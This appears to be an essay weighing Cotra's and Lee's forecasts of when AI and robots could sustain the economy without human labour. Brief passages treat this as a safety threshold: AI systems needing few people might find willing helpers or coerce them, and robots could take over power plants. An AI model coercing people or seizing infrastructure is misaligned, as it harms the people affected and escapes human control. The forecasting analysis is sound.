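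Frequent breakdowns are tolerable if robots can repair one another with little labour. In the simple model, a robot that lasted only a week would have to do the work of 26 people to replace itself in time. But if another robot could change the worn motor in two hours, the two would lose only four working hours a week between them, plus the labour needed to make the motor. Repair is one of the hardest manual jobs to automate, so the strength of this objection depends partly on how dexterous robots become.

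Cotra asked whether Lee would extrapolate if everyone agreed that robot bodies were good enough and production was doubling every year. Lee accepted that manufacturing costs fall predictably once production takes off, but said reliability improves less predictably. Ten years ago, the self-driving car company Waymo already had software that handled 99% of cases correctly, and nobody could tell how long it would take to reach 99.99%.

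Lee also suspects that some human abilities depend on biology. A cut finger heals, and no factory can make a machine part that does the same. Aeroplanes outperform birds in many ways, but engineers are nowhere near building an artificial bird that can land on a branch. Cotra replies that very capable AI might skip today's robots and develop tiny, partly biological machines that copy themselves. Lee thinks this could take decades, and neither can point to much evidence. Cotra's ten-year forecast includes this route, so someone who thinks it very unlikely has reason to choose a later date than Cotra's.

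### What chip workers know but haven't written down

Lee imagines that everybody who works in the chip industry disappears but the machines and textbooks remain. The rest of humanity might need decades to restart the plants. In Taiwan, thousands of people know things such as which settings prevent a fault on one particular machine, and much of this knowledge isn't in any book.

Cotra replies that companies would profit from automating these jobs, so they would train AI systems on them while the experts were still there. She adds that future AI systems might be so good at learning that they could read the textbooks, do the work badly at first and improve by trial and error.

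The reply about training is stronger because automation would probably happen gradually, leaving plenty of time to record what workers do. Trial and error would be slow in a chip plant because each complete test takes about 90 days. Simulations and tests of single steps would help, but the AI systems would have to keep the plant's other equipment working in the meantime.

Lee also doubts that replacing the workers would be hugely profitable, since it might only save their salaries without making the plant run much faster. Collier and Cotra answer that the profit would come from building more plants. AI companies want more chips than TSMC can make, and the United States lacks trained people to run new plants. Lee agrees that more plants would be profitable, but suspects that the shortage is of expertise, which robot bodies wouldn't supply.

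The incentive is weaker further up the supply chain. Collier points out that chips also depend on mines, transport and thousands of obscure components, and a company might not bother to train an AI for each of these. Cotra expects general-purpose robots to solve this. Early software automated chess and arithmetic separately, but language models learned coding, essay writing and conversation at about the same time because they trained on a broad range of text. Robots might learn physical skills in the same way, but Rivière and Denain found only weak transfer, which suggests that this had barely begun in early 2026.

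### The last jobs and where they are

Cotra asked Lee about an easier milestone, in which AI systems keep themselves going by directing a thousand people without special skills. Lee thinks it would take tens of millions of people, because the jobs that robots can't do are spread across the world. Lee also thinks that AI could run a whole society by directing people at least a decade before robots could do everything, but hopes that people would refuse to take part.

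Simple arithmetic supports Lee's point. If robots took over 99% of the work at a mine that needs 50 workers, the remaining 1% would amount to half a job. But if someone had to be on site at every hour of the week in case a machine got stuck, the mine would need at least four people working 40 hours each, or 8% of the original workforce. Every other remote site would need similar cover. Companies could reduce this number by letting machines wait for a travelling repair crew, but they would lose production in the meantime.

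Even some famous autonomous machines need more people than they appear to. Brooks writes that three groups support Waymo's cars. Some people take calls from passengers, others send remote instructions to cars that can't handle a situation, and gig workers close doors that passengers have left open. Every delivery by a food robot involves at least three people, including the customer and a remote operator who can take over. These workers may cost little compared with the drivers they replace, but the service would eventually stop without them.

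Cotra guesses that today's AI systems need tens of millions of people to sustain them, and she would like the number to be measured properly. The number matters for safety well before it reaches zero, because AI systems that needed only a few hundred or a few thousand people could perhaps find enough who were willing to help or whom they could coerce.

### Slow spread, regulation and choice

Lee's dates also reflect years of watching robots that worked well but spread slowly, such as Starship's delivery robots. Waymo has largely solved driverless driving, but it still has to build or buy cars, get approval and expand city by city. Brooks counted five major American cities with Waymo service in 2025 and expected ten in 2026. Waymo took its cars off freeways in May 2026 after safety incidents.

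Doubling every year is still fast. If Waymo kept doubling, it would serve 50 cities in early 2029, which is compatible with Brooks's prediction that this won't happen before 2028. Waymo's growth is evidence of a long delay between a working prototype and wide use, but it doesn't show that adoption must stay slow once it begins.

On Planned Obsolescence, Cotra doubts that regulation, culture or physical bottlenecks would delay adoption within the AI industry by more than a couple of years after the technology was ready. AI companies are keen to automate, they don't face the rules that apply to many consumer businesses, and they could buy or replace slower suppliers. Much of the supply chain would already be using earlier AI systems, so upgrading would be quick.

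This seems plausible for AI laboratories and chip designers. It is less convincing for power lines and mines, where permits and lawsuits already take years and a company couldn't avoid them by buying its supplier. Robots also spread most easily where companies can redesign the workplace. Rivière and Denain found that warehouse robots pick items with over 99% reliability, helped by stable surroundings and simple tasks, whereas construction sites change constantly.

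Forethought notes that people may also choose not to automate physical labour completely. A law requiring human workers in power plants would slow the spread of robots there, but it might not do much to delay self-sufficiency as Cotra defines it, because capable robots working nearby could take over the plants once the people were gone. To prevent that, governments would have to limit the number of capable robots or where companies put them, and rival countries would have to do the same.

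### Why economists' dates are later

Some forecasters expect automating office work alone to take longer than Cotra expects for the whole economy. An essay from Epoch AI gives a median of about 20 years for the full automation of remote work, and cites the economist William Nordhaus's view that AI may take more than 100 years to surpass people at almost everything. On these timelines, there would be no fully automated industry by 2036 even if robot bodies were perfect.

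Others could agree with Cotra about office work and still expect a long wait before robots can do physical work. On Binder's figures, manual tasks make up about a third of all labour, so if AI did everything else, output could triple before the economy ran short of workers. If robots took 30 years to catch up, that tripling would amount to growth of only 3.7% a year. Growth might be faster if AI also invented better tools for manual workers, but it would still be far slower than doubling every year. Jones and Tonetti's argument about weak links leads to a similar conclusion.

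Binder's calculations can't settle this disagreement because they start after machines have learned every job. This is partly why Grilo complains that the calculations provide little evidence about how likely such growth is. Someone could accept Binder's growth rates and still share Lee's 50-year median.

### How much of the gap comes from build time

Lee expects it to take 10 to 20 years to get from a prototype with all of a person's physical abilities to between 100 million and a billion cheap, repairable robots. Subtracting that from the 50-year median puts the prototype 30 to 40 years away. Cotra allows a couple of years after the technology is ready, which puts capable AI and robots about eight years away.

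On these figures, 22 to 32 years of the 40-year gap come from disagreement about when robots will be capable, and the other 8 to 18 from disagreement about how long they will take to build and spread. This split is approximate because it relies on subtracting from medians. Lee's 10 to 20 years also include the time needed to make robots cheaper and more durable, so construction alone probably explains even less of the gap.

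The table shows how long it would take to make as many robots as Lee has in mind, starting from the third-quarter 2026 rate of 64,000 humanoids a year. It assumes that robots never wear out and that growth never slows.

| Doubling time of production | 100 million robots | 1 billion robots |
|---|---|---|
| 9 months | 8 years | 10 years |
| 1 year | 10 years | 13 years |
| 18 months | 14 years | 19 years |

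Lee's range is therefore about what we would expect if production doubled every 9 to 18 months. Cotra expects companies to automate physical work while the software is still improving, so many of the robots would already exist when AI became able to do every job. If production were still at today's level at that point, Cotra's couple of years would be far too short to make 100 million robots.

If humanoid production doubled every year from now on, companies would have made about 55 million by early 2036. If it doubled every 18 months, they would have made about 10 million. Even 10 million might be enough to replace the tens of millions of people in Cotra's guess, since each robot could work as many hours as four people. So build time alone doesn't rule out Cotra's date. But customers would have to buy millions of robots that couldn't yet do every job, and the robots' bodies would have to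 be good enough for better software to use later.

### What would change their minds

Cotra would like to see graphs of how fast robot hands are improving and how many humanoids companies make. Cotra would also like to know whether somebody could build an excellent hand for $100 million, because that would show whether the obstacle is knowledge or profit. If general-purpose robot software made no progress over the next couple of years, Cotra would expect the robot route to take longer, and would also forecast later dates if machines of any kind weren't taking over more of the work of producing chips and power.

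Lee will watch the number of humanoids and what they can do, and especially their cost and how easy they are to repair. A rapid rise in numbers, even of mediocre humanoids, would be a sign that Lee was wrong. If robotics advanced quickly but companies made few humanoids, Lee would conclude that people still had an essential role. Specialised machines would then do 95% to 99% of each job, and people would do the rest.

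The evidence from 2026 is mixed on Lee's test. Humanoid shipments are on course to more than triple in a year, but by Counterpoint's count, fewer than one in five of those shipped in the first half went to factories or warehouses. Rivière and Denain found that other types of robot usually suit industrial tasks better than humanoids. Amazon's Vulcan, for example, is a fixed arm that handles warehouse items at close to human speed and calls for a person when it can't manage one. Lee expects this division of work to last.
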